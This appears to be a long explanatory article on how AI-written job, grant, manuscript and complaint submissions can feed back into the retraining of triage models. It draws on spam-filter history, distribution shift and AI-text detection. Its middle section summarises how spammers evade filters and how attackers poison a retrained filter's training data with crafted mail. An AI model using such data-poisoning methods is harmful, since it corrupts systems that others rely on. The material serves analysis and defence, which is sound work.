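# Feedback Loops When AI-Generated Submissions Train AI Triage Systems

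## How a triage model comes to learn from machine-written submissions

A triage model is software that scores, ranks or routes the submissions an institution receives, such as job applications, manuscripts, grant proposals, consumer complaints or bug reports, so that staff can decide which to accept, reject or read first. Many triage models learn from past cases, and their operators update them as new cases accumulate. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people and organisations have written a growing share of these submissions with AI, sometimes with the aim of scoring well. A model updated on these submissions learns from text that its own earlier behaviour may have helped to shape. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes the general pattern as a feedback loop in which a model's predictions change its surroundings, which then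 supply the data for later training.

### What goes in, what comes out, and what retraining does

Mozilla's *Teaching machines to triage Firefox bugs* (2019) describes one such model, BugBug, which uses a new bug report's title, first comment, keywords and flags to predict which component of the software it belongs to, so that the right engineers see it sooner. BugBug assigns a bug only when its confidence passes 60%, according to VentureBeat's *Mozilla's BugBug classifies Firefox bug reports with AI*. Other triage models output a number (such as a 0.81 chance that a proposal deserves full review), a ranking or a flag.

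To produce any of these, the model needs past cases, each labeled with its answer, such as "networking component" for a bug or "funded" for a proposal. Mozilla had two decades of bugs that its contributors had reviewed and assigned by hand. Its engineers "rolled back" each bug to its state at filing, because a model trained on later edits would rely on information that new reports don't contain.

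Fitting a model means choosing its internal numbers, the parameters, so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Write x_i for the text and details of past case i, y_i for its label, and f_θ(x) for the model's output when its parameters are θ. Fitting picks the θ that minimises the average error over n stored cases:

(1/n) × Σ error( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

If proposals with detailed budgets won funding more often, training gives budget detail more weight. Training doesn't account for why those proposals won, so a phrase that merely tended to accompany good proposals gains weight just as a real merit does.

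Operators retrain a triage model by fitting it again on newer submissions and their labels, then deploying the result. They do this because products, rules and vocabulary change and the old model becomes outdated. But the old model was already sorting the newer submissions as they came in, so retraining on them can cause problems.

### Models that are only prompted

A general language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, can do triage without this fitting. Staff write an instruction and a rubric (a scoring guide), paste in the submission and ask for a grade. The model's parameters come from its developer's training on a huge body of general text, and grading submissions does not change them, so a prompted model seems to be outside the feedback loop.

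In practice, past submissions can influence the model in several ways. Staff may paste recent accepted and rejected cases into the prompt as examples, or rewrite the rubric after a season in which nearly everyone scored full marks for clarity. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the institution's stored cases. It then differs from a fitted model mostly in size.

Another route leaves the language model unchanged and fits a small model on top of its grades. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, built such a tool to study applications to an American master's programme in public policy. A language model graded each essay from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as grammar, voice and commitment to public service. Five admissions officers then rated up to 100 essays each, and the researchers weighted the seven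 grades so that their total predicted the officers' ratings. The correlation was 70%. They built the tool for research rather than for admissions, but any admissions office could copy the design. Half of the essays in the rating exercise were probably AI-written, so machine-written text helped to set the weights even though the language model itself did not change.

### One grant application, once round the loop

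Suppose a funding agency uses a trained triage model to decide which proposals its reviewers see first. The steps in this example are ordinary.

1. **The applicant drafts with AI.** She gives a language model her notes and the call for proposals, and gets back fluent text that follows the call closely.
2. **The triage model scores the proposal.** It turns the abstract and a few details into a number, 0.81, and places the proposal in the top fifth of the queue.
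3. **Staff act on the score.** Reviewers read the top of the queue with care. Proposals near the bottom get a quick look, or a rejection without review.
4. **The agency stores the case with a label.** The abstract goes into the database, marked "funded".
5. **Analysts fit the next model.** A year later they take the stored cases, the newest included, and choose new parameters.
6. **Applicants learn what passed.** The agency publishes its awards. Applicants, grant consultants and the developers of writing tools can all study the winning abstracts, and the next round of drafting starts from there.

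The loop closes in three places: the text, the label and the submitter's behaviour.

The text closes the loop because proposals that passed one year become training material for the tools that write the next year's proposals. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, point out that language models train on published papers and public records of funded projects. They obtained confidential proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from two large American universities, including unfunded ones, and added all public awards from the two agencies. When the same investigator used more AI, the proposal was closer in meaning to what the agency had funded the year before. Among awards, moving from low to high AI involvement was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile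 points at NSF and 4 at NIH. Rewriting old abstracts with a language model hardly changed their distinctiveness, so the convergence probably lies in the ideas as well as the wording. These are correlations in field data from agencies that select by peer review. They show AI-assisted text drifting towards past winners, which is an ingredient of the loop, but no triage model was involved.

The label completes the feedback loop when it depends on the model's score. A proposal that the model ranked last may be labelled "rejected" only because no reviewer opened it. Fybish and Susnjak give the standard example from lending, where a bank's later data contain only the loans that an earlier model led it to approve. In the extreme case, the database stores the model's own decision as the correct label. An independent label avoids this because it records a judgement or outcome that does not depend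 on the model's score.

Submitters close the feedback loop when they change what they send because of how they expect it to score. Fybish and Susnjak class this loop as adversarial, although it doesn't require dishonesty. An applicant can contribute to it just by copying the structure of a winning abstract. The lesson she would draw from funding results depends on the agency. Qian and colleagues found that high AI involvement was associated with a funding probability about 4 percentage points higher at NIH, but found no significant association at NSF.

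An agency can block one of these routes without blocking the others. For example, if reviewers read every proposal without seeing its score, the labels no longer depend on the model, but the text and the applicants' habits still might.

### How much of the intake machines now write

Researchers have estimated the machine-written share in four main ways, and the method matters about as much as the number.

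Commercial detectors are also trained models, and they score one document at a time. Isley and colleagues used GPTZero. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) ran another detector, Pangram, on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions to the journal *Organization Science*. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) screened manuscripts sent to ten cancer journals. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2023, revised 2025) applied a detector to complaints sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator.

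Word-frequency methods estimate the share of AI text in a whole collection without classifying each document. The researcher measures how often each word occurs in human text and in AI text, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the collection. Qian and colleagues used this method, as did Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, also on CFPB complaints.

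For lawsuits that people file without a lawyer, Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, combined three indicators of style and counted only the excess over the level in filings from before ChatGPT. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used logs from the job platform Freelancer.com that showed who had clicked its built-in AI letter writer, so they did not have to infer AI use from style.

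| Intake | Machine-written share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays, 2025 | 56% of applicants sent at least one essay written mainly by AI | Detector, high-confidence verdicts only (Isley and colleagues) |
| Management manuscripts, February 2026 | More than half show some AI writing | Detector, abstracts (Gartenberg and colleagues) |
| Cancer research manuscripts, 2024 | 23% of abstracts | Detector (Evanko and Di Natale) |
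| Federal complaints without a lawyer or a court form, late 2022 to 2025 | 13.9%, net of the earlier baseline | Style indicators (Cohen-Sasson) |
| Consumer finance complaints, August 2024 | 17.7% of text | Word frequencies (Liang and colleagues) |
| Consumer finance complaints, March 2024 | 9.8% of complaints | Detector, scores of 99% or more (Shin and colleagues) |
| Freelance cover letters, 2023 | 16.8% | Click logs (Cui and colleagues) |

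These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. The admissions figure counts applicants who had at least one of five essays flagged, which gives a higher number than counting essays would. The two CFPB rows describe the same database a few months apart, yet one figure is nearly twice the other. This seems to be mostly because one estimates the share of text that is AI-written, while the other counts only complaints that a detector scored as near-certain. The click logs are the most reliable measurement, but they miss every letter that a worker wrote with ChatGPT in another window. Surveys give much higher figures. Fortune (2025) reported that three in four American job seekers polish their applications with AI, which would include correcting a single sentence.

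False positives probably inflate the totals only slightly. Evanko and Di Natale's detector flagged 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, and Liang and colleagues' baseline was 1.5%. Missed AI text is a bigger concern. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 old abstracts and trained detectors on the results. Detectors trained only on a vendor's earlier models caught over 99% of rewrites just before one change of model generation and 3.8% just after it. This was a controlled simulation, but the commercial detector they tested also missed most rewrites from the same new model. The shares in the table, especially the recent ones, are therefore more likely too low than too high.

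Words typical of AI writing can become less common even if AI use does not fall. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words that language models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The rate rose by between 27% and 54% after ChatGPT's release. By 2026 it had dropped well below its peak at NSF and UKRI but was still rising at NIH. Newer models may use fewer of these words, writers may have learnt to delete them, or AI use may have declined, and Naser's data are not enough to tell which.

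The table also leaves a gap that better detectors would not fill, because it shows that machine-written text arrives in bulk but not how much of it submitters wrote to please a triage model. People sort the best-measured intakes here; admissions officers read the essays, and editors screened the manuscripts. Freelancer.com ranks applications by algorithm, but according to Cui and colleagues it uses workers' past reviews, not the wording of their letters.

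### Who documents retraining

There is little public documentation of retraining. The best-described triage model trained on past submissions is Mozilla's BugBug. Mozilla also lists a related model that classifies bugs by type, using labels taken automatically from existing bug records. By early 2019, BugBug had sorted about 350 bugs with 93% accuracy. All of this predates ChatGPT, so it documents how triage models learn from past submissions, but not from machine-written ones.

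Many known examples are British because the British government publishes records of its algorithmic tools once they are in public pilots or live use. The record most explicit about retraining covers a model that the Department for Work and Pensions uses to screen two million messages a month from benefit claimants for signs of risk of harm. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) quotes the record, which states that the department can retrain the model "if accuracy or precision become unacceptable". About 15 in every 100 flagged messages are truly risky, and the model catches about four-fifths of all risky messages. Case managers read every message, flagged or not, so the department can in principle gather labels for the messages the model passed over, which most users of triage models cannot do.

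A machine-learning tool is the first to handle every email sent to the main correspondence address of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), according to the FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* record. This is good evidence that a model processes incoming mail, but weak evidence of a feedback loop. Another British team introduced machine-written text during development, before any member of the public could submit it. Data in government's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog* (2026) explains that the team built and tested its email tool on synthetic messages from a language model, so it did not have to handle real inboxes.

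AI detectors also act as triage models when institutions reject submissions based on their scores. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected 178 submissions to one of its 2026 tracks (18.4% of the track) without review after screening with the detector Pangram. Pangram's developer retrains it as new language models appear. But Gartenberg and colleagues write that the company's contract with *Organization Science* required it to delete the journal's submissions and barred it from training on them, so those submissions were not used to train later versions.

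None of this is field evidence of the full loop, in which an operator retrains a triage model on submissions that people wrote with AI to satisfy the previous version. Employers and complaint bureaus may well be doing this, but they have less reason than a British ministry to publish the details.

### Floods without a loop

Much of the public alarm about AI-written submissions concerns their volume, which is a separate problem from models learning from them. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking new stories because AI-generated ones had overwhelmed its editors. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, published on Schneier on Security, treats this as typical of what courts, journals and legislators now face. Complaints to the CFPB about credit reporting rose 182% over the monthly average of the previous two years, and the law firm Orrick (2026) notes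 that the bureau named language models and AI agents among several likely causes. In the federal courts, filings by people without lawyers rose from about 4,150 a quarter to 6,420, by Cohen-Sasson's count.

A flood like this takes up staff time and may push an institution into buying a triage model. A model learns from the flood only if someone stores the cases with labels and trains the model on them. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes a flood that did not create a feedback loop. The news outlet advertised for an engineer and received more than 400 applications within 12 hours. Many answered the question about why they wanted the job in the same four-sentence pattern, assembled from the advertisement and the outlet's "About" page. The Markup does not screen with AI. One employee read the applications, and the outlet took its advertisement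 off the big job boards within a day. If it had instead saved the applications with its verdicts and trained a screening model on them, the model would probably have learnt to associate the four-sentence pattern with rejection, and the next wave of applicants would have had a reason to drop it.

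## Spam filters as the first triage models retrained on adapting senders

Email filtering is the oldest well-documented case of a triage model that operators retrain while senders adapt to it. A spam filter sorts mail into an inbox and a junk folder. It learns from mail that people have already sorted, and spammers rewrite their messages when too few get through. Researchers have studied this contest since the late 1990s, so the record is longer than any yet available on AI-written applications or manuscripts.

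### Scoring a message by its words

Many early filters used a method called naive Bayes. The filter counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past legitimate mail, then combines those counts for the words in a new message. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, write the calculation as a sum of logarithms, which in the case of email comes to:

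log [ P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) ] = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

Adding the logarithms of ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the filter starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio for each word. As an example with invented figures, suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1, and a message contains three words the filter has counted.

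| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| free | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

The product is 20 × 3 × 0.1 = 6, so the odds of spam are 6 to 1 and the probability is 6/7, or 86%. If the cut-off is 50%, the message goes to the junk folder. The spammer then adds the word "agenda", which occurs in 1% of spam and 8% of legitimate mail. This divides the odds by 8, to 6 to 8, so the probability falls to 43% and the message reaches the inbox, although it still advertises the same loan.

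Retraining fixes this. Recipients mark the new messages as spam, the operator recounts the words, and "agenda" might now turn up in 8% of spam too. Its ratio becomes 1, and the message scores 86% again. But "agenda" also no longer lowers the spam score of a genuine message about a meeting.

### How live mail differs from a test set

Researchers at first treated spam filtering as ordinary text classification, splitting a fixed collection of messages into training and test sets. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, argued that this approach missed most of what makes a live filter hard to run. His data came from a handful of real mailboxes and archives.

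The proportion of spam keeps changing. In one user's mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. In the example above, the starting odds of spam would then vary from about 1:2 to 9:1, and a message with the same three words would have a 74% chance of being spam on one day and a 98% chance on another.

The two kinds of error also differ in severity. A spam message in the inbox is a small annoyance, while a legitimate message in the junk folder can mean a lost contract. One early filter therefore discarded a message only if the probability of spam passed 99.9%, which the loan advertisement would never have reached. Fawcett pointed out that only the user knows how much harm each error does. If blocking a good message is ten times as bad as delivering a spam, the swings in that one user's mail cover nearly half the range of conditions for comparing two filters, so the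 better filter could easily change from one week to the next.

Spam topics also come and go. Fawcett ran a statistical test for sudden bursts of words on an archive of spam from 2002. Words from the "Nigerian money" scam rose sharply in a single week, "christmas" appeared late in the year, and words like "free" recurred all year. In April 2003, spammers advertised "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards so heavily that the New York Times covered it, but within months few of the campaign's words still predicted spam.

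All of this would happen even if spammers didn't know about filters, but they disguise text specifically to get past them. Spammers broke up telltale words with stray punctuation and padded their messages with ordinary vocabulary. Developers responded by stripping out the punctuation and counting it as another sign of spam. Fawcett suggested that people who build such models might have to "consider the effects of mining on their task environment". Researchers studying performative prediction later expressed this idea mathematically.

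### Filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game between a spammer and the operator of a naive Bayes filter, in which each side knows almost everything about the other. The spammer knows the filter's word counts and cut-off. The operator knows how much the spammer loses with each change to a message and gains from a delivered one, and has a first batch of training mail that nobody has tampered with. Dalvi and colleagues admit that real players could only guess roughly at this information.

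In the experiments, the spammer earned 20 units for each spam that got through and paid one unit for each word added or replaced, so changing up to about 20 words was worthwhile. The operator gained 1 unit for sorting a message correctly, lost 1 for delivering a spam, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. (The model also lets the operator pay to measure features of a message, but with email this costs next to nothing.)

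The spammer moves first, by finding the cheapest set of changes that would bring a message's score below the cut-off. If those changes cost less than a delivered message is worth, the spammer makes them. Later work on strategic classification studies best responses of this kind in general. The operator then moves, knowing how the spammer thinks. For any message x′ that arrives, the new filter works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

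P_new(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x that the spammer would send as x′

A message that looks innocent, but that lies just where a disguised spam would end up, now looks more suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this in simulations on stored mail. The main set had 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows the results when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10 units.

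| What the spammer did | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | not tested |
| Added words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Swapped words for synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

The spammer's tampering even helped legitimate senders a little. The ordinary filter wrongly blocked two legitimate messages, while the adversary-aware filter blocked none when the spammer added words. A spammer who disguises everything rarely sends plain spam, so a legitimate message that resembles plain spam becomes less suspicious. The test favored the adversary-aware filter, though, because the simulated spammer followed exactly the strategy the filter was designed to counter.

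They also simulated many rounds of the game. In each round they trained a new naive Bayes model on the tampered mail, using the filter's own classifications as labels, and the spammer then tried to evade that model. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance alternated between two levels, with no lasting improvement for either side. The ordinary words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, the next model treated them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to using them.

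### Retraining on mail that an attacker helped to write

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied spam filtering without assuming that the training mail was clean. They considered an organisation that uses SpamBayes, a popular free filter, and retrains it periodically, for example every week, on everyone's pooled incoming mail. An outsider can influence the training data by sending mail to the organisation. The attackers in the study wanted to make the filter useless so that its owner would switch it off.

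The attack messages contain large amounts of ordinary vocabulary. When the organisation labels them as spam and retrains its filter, the filter starts treating ordinary words as signs of spam. On a public collection of mail, about 100 attack messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter. A narrower attack aimed to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, and an attacker who knew a lot about that message could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

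The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the attack messages were very long. At a 2% share, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other training mail. Nelson and colleagues also assumed the weekly schedule. They trained filters offline on contaminated collections and did not follow a live filter from week to week.

Every label in this study was correct, since the attack messages were spam and a careful person would have marked them that way. Independent labels keep a model from learning its own mistakes, but they don't stop senders from choosing the words in the labeled messages.

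Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that measures the effect of each message before the filter learns from it. They trained a small filter with and without the message, and discarded the message if it caused many more errors on legitimate mail. In a small trial, this defence discarded every message from the broad attack and no ordinary spam. It failed against the narrow attack, which affects only how the filter classifies a message that hasn't arrived yet.

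Retraining can go wrong even without an attacker. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) studied eight and eleven months of mail from two real users. Recent spam is easy to collect, but recent legitimate mail ("ham") is private and someone has to label it, so an operator may be tempted to update only the spam. When the researchers combined new spam with old legitimate mail from the first user, the filter caught nearly all spam but wrongly blocked far more legitimate mail, because it had learnt to recognise new messages by their date stamps, server names and similar traces. After they removed those traces, mixing old and new mail did little harm.

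An employer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it adds this year's rejected applications, many of them AI-written, to an archive of successful ones from before ChatGPT. The model could then learn to reject AI-style writing only because that style appears in the newer applications, which were all rejected. This would be harder to fix than the email case, because the employer can't remove the writing style from an application the way it could remove a date stamp.

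### Filters that label their own mail

Labeling takes human time, so developers looked for ways to retrain without it. Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, tried this on spam blogs, which are fake blogs made to raise other sites' search rankings. They built five classifiers, each using a different aspect of a blog, such as its words, outgoing links or formatting tags, and had the five vote on each blog.

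After every 100 blogs, the system checked how often each pair of classifiers agreed. If a pair's agreement had dropped below 95% of its original level, it retrained both, using the whole group's combined predictions as labels. The method relies on a spammer being unlikely to change every aspect of a blog at once, so the classifiers that still work can supply labels for retraining the ones that don't.

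The five classifiers learnt from 1,400 hand-labelled blogs from 2005 and then processed 1,500 from 2006. As a group, they were 93% accurate without retraining. Retraining all five after every batch raised accuracy to 95.1% with the group's own labels and 96.4% with human labels, so the group's own labels gave a bit over 60% of the improvement that human labels gave. Retraining only the pairs of classifiers that had stopped agreeing gave 95.0% accuracy with about a quarter as many retrainings.

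This result is encouraging, but the test conditions were favorable. The group started out 93% accurate, so most of the labels it gave itself were right. The 2006 blogs were also easier to classify than the 2005 ones, and the test covered only that one step between years. Chinavle and colleagues warn that classifiers can agree and all be wrong. Agreement is therefore a poor way to detect a change by spammers that fools several classifiers in the same way, and a language model that rewrites a whole page could plausibly produce such a change.

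SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, takes a more cautious approach. It gives each message points according to a large set of rules, many written by people, and by default marks a message as spam at 5 points. It also contains a Bayesian learner of the kind described above, which it can train automatically on messages that the rules clearly identify as spam or legitimate. According to the project's documentation, the default settings use a message as a legitimate example only if it scores below 0.1 points and as a spam example only if it scores 12 or more.

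The documentation describes two other safeguards. The score that decides whether to learn from a message excludes the learner's own points, so the learner's output can't directly reinforce itself. To be learned as spam, a message also needs at least 3 points from its header and 3 from its body, so evidence from only one of them isn't enough.

The labels therefore come from software, but mostly not from the part that learns. This breaks the most direct feedback loop, in which the learner trains on its own labels, but leaves a general weakness of model-made labels. If the rules miss a new kind of spam, it may score below 0.1 and enter the training data as legitimate mail. The learner is also trained mainly on easy cases, although it would learn more from doubtful ones.

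### Filters facing AI-written mail

Old filters lose accuracy even without any AI-written mail. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman and Basta (2025) tested five conventional classifiers on text messages. The classifiers were over 99% accurate on a well-known collection from more than a decade ago, but only 53% to 64% accurate on messages that included spam reported between 2020 and 2023, where guessing would give 50%. The worst caught only 7% of the new spam. A language model fine-tuned on the same old collection was 90% accurate on the newer messages, and 96% accurate when its prompt included five recent spam messages.

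Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, found a similar decline for links in phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. A classifier trained on links from 2016 caught 86% of phishing links from that year but only 57% of those from 2024. One trained on 2021 links caught 69% of the 2024 ones. A statistical correction, which overturns a verdict when the link looks more like the opposite class, raised detection of the 2024 links to 74% for the older classifier and 81% for the newer one. Newer training data helped but didn't bring detection back to 86%, and roughly a fifth of harmless links still set off false alarms.

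AI-written text seems to add to the problem. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten phishing detectors, including SpamAssassin, on human-written and AI-written messages without retraining them. Nine did worse on the AI-written messages. The detector that was best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two kinds of message came from different collections, so some of the gap may not be due to AI.

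*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) summarises another experiment, in which accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, cite one in which older kinds of classifier, trained on old collections, lost up to 40 percentage points on synthetic mail. In their own tests, they prompted two language models to sort original emails and AI-reworded versions of them. Rewording lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy but raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's by up to two points.

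Chen and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the drops. In human-written mail, phishing used noticeably more persuasion, such as appeals to authority or warnings that time is short, than legitimate mail did. This difference nearly disappeared in AI-written mail, mostly because the legitimate mail was also full of persuasion. A filter that relied on persuasive language would lose much of its evidence, even if no spammer had tried to hide such language.

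There is less evidence on how far retraining restores accuracy. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) trained three conventional classifiers on ordinary phishing alone, then on both ordinary and AI-reworded phishing. Adding the reworded examples improved detection of reworded phishing. This was a laboratory test on one type of attack, and no comparable study follows a deployed filter before and after such an update.

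Retraining on one language model's output may also not help much with another's. When Chen and colleagues kept the prompts the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing messages, every detector's success rate changed. On messages from DeepSeek's model, one detector caught 7% and another caught 88%. An operator who retrains on this year's AI-written spam may have to start again when spammers switch to a newer model.

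It may be better to change what the filter looks at. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector trained only on older phishing and harmless mail. It still scored 91% on 333 AI-written phishing emails, on a measure that combines how much phishing a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. Chen and colleagues attribute this kind of result to the detector's use of social-engineering cues, such as impersonation and urgency, which carry over better than wording does. But their finding about persuasion suggests that some of these cues will weaken as more legitimate mail is AI-written.

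### Why an application is not like a spam message

The mechanics of spam filtering apply to any triage model that learns from text. Once enough weak grant proposals copy a phrase from past winners, retraining removes the weight the phrase had gained, even for applicants who used it truthfully.

The comparison doesn't hold for labels. Spam filters had a steady supply of independent labels that were easy to collect, because recipients could usually recognize spam by looking at it. Some cases were always doubtful. In the tests by Toth and colleagues, both language models labelled most spam as valid mail, partly because aggressive marketing and ordinary newsletters look alike. But a recipient who dislikes a message is right about it almost by definition. An employer has to wait months to find out whether a new hire is any good, and usually never finds out about the people it rejected.

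The bigger difference is in who adapts. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues set up, only spammers change their messages. The adversary-aware filter depends on this, since it treats signs of disguise as evidence of spam. Most spammers were unwelcome anyway, so it hardly mattered if a filter made things harder for all of them. With job applications, strong and weak candidates use the same writing tools and study the same advice. A filter that treated AI writing as a disguise would have counted it against more than half the applicants in the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, quite possibly including the best one.

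## How machine writing shifts the data a triage model sees

A triage model loses accuracy when submitters start writing with AI, just as a spam filter does when the mail changes. Both are examples of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Machine writing can cause several kinds of shift, and the remedy depends on the kind.

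### Which part of the data changes

Write x for the text of a submission and y for its true quality, such as whether a manuscript deserves publication. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each combination of text and quality occurs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) factors it in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each kind of text arrives, P(y) is the mix of good and bad submissions, and P(y | x) is the chance that a submission is good given its text. A triage model tries to estimate P(y | x). Research manuscripts can illustrate changes in all three.

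In covariate shift, the mix of submissions, P(x), changes, but the relationship between a submission's text and its quality, P(y | x), stays the same. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) ran an AI-text detector on papers posted to arXiv, a public archive of research papers. It flagged almost nothing in 2022, but by August 2026 it flagged 23% of prose passages in mathematics and 41% in computer science. This would be a pure covariate shift if each kind of text still implied the same quality as before.

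In label shift, the proportion of good and bad submissions, P(y), changes, but the submissions within each group read as they did before. Suppose AI makes weak papers quicker to produce, and the share of submissions worth publishing falls from 40% to 20%. Editors then see more weak papers, but of the same kind as before.

In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in three archives. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. This is a correlation in field data, and publication is only a rough measure of quality, but a triage model that had learnt to reward complex prose would now favour the wrong papers.

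*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested an automated scorer directly, using 200 essays from each of ten language models, written for a graduate admissions test. Expert raters, who didn't know that AI had written any of the essays, gave GPT-4o's an average of 4.67 out of 6. The test's scoring software, e-rater, gave the same essays an average of 5.32, and its average was higher than the raters' for all ten models. Its developers calibrated e-rater on human essays, using features such as grammatical errors, word length and organisation. These features track quality well in human writing, but the AI essays combined almost faultless language with shallow content. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap may be different now.

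### A hidden variable

Concept shift can occur even if nothing changes within human writing or within AI writing. Among manuscripts with complex prose, the chance that one is good is an average over the two groups:

P(good | complex) = P(human | complex) × P(good | complex, human) + P(AI | complex) × P(good | complex, AI)

Suppose that, among manuscripts with complex prose, 60% of the human-written ones and 30% of the AI-written ones are good. When people write all of these manuscripts, 60% are good. When AI writes 70% of them, the share falls to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%. Complex prose is then a much weaker sign of quality for a triage model whose only input is the prose.

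*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes many concept shifts in tabular data to missing variables. In this example, the missing variable is whether a human or an AI wrote the text. If the operator recorded it, the model could learn separate relationships for human and AI text, and the growth of AI writing would only be a covariate shift. This is a good reason for an institution to want an AI detector even if it doesn't object to AI writing.

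### What more data can fix

Covariate shift is the easiest to fix with data because the old labels are still correct. The operator can collect more examples of the newly common texts, or give more weight to the old examples that resemble them. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the standard weight, q(x)/p(x), where p is how common a kind of text used to be and q is how common it is now. If a style has gone from 5% of submissions to 20%, each old example of it counts four times. Weighting can't help with a style that didn't exist when the data were collected, so the operator may still need to collect new examples when a new language model comes out.

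*Shift Happens* (2021) describes a correction for label shift that uses Bayes' theorem and needs only the new proportion of good manuscripts. For example, a manuscript that the model gave a 70% chance of being good when 40% of all manuscripts were good has odds of 7:3. If only 20% are good now, the starting odds have fallen from 2:3 to 1:4. The manuscript's odds fall by the same factor, which lowers its chance of being good to 47%.

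Concept shift is harder because the old labels are now misleading. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 older manuscripts with complex prose, 60% of them good, and the editors add 500 new ones, 39% of them good. A model fitted to the whole archive would estimate that 59% of such manuscripts are good. Adding more old cases makes the estimate worse, and adding new texts without labels doesn't help, because the texts alone give P(x) and not P(y | x). The operator needs new independent labels and has to discount the old ones.

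It is also hard to tell which shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone can't distinguish label shift from covariate shift. In practice the two probably occur together. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls such joint shifts the most realistic kind and warns that a remedy for one shift can't handle the combination.

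### Detection across 23 language models

Operators usually have to rely on a detector to tell which stored submissions are machine-written. Nakajima and Mizuno tested how well detectors keep working as language models change.

The 4,000 abstracts appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* from 2009 to 2018. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released the 23 model versions between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version reduced an abstract to bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract. Nakajima and Mizuno set each detector's threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of other human-written abstracts. Each detector was trained on output from a different set of versions.

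| Versions in the detector's training data | Share of rewrites it caught |
|---|---|
| The version it was judging | Median 99.9% |
| That version and the vendor's earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| Only the vendor's earlier ones | At least 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Only the vendor's earliest one in the study | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later OpenAI versions, but 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |

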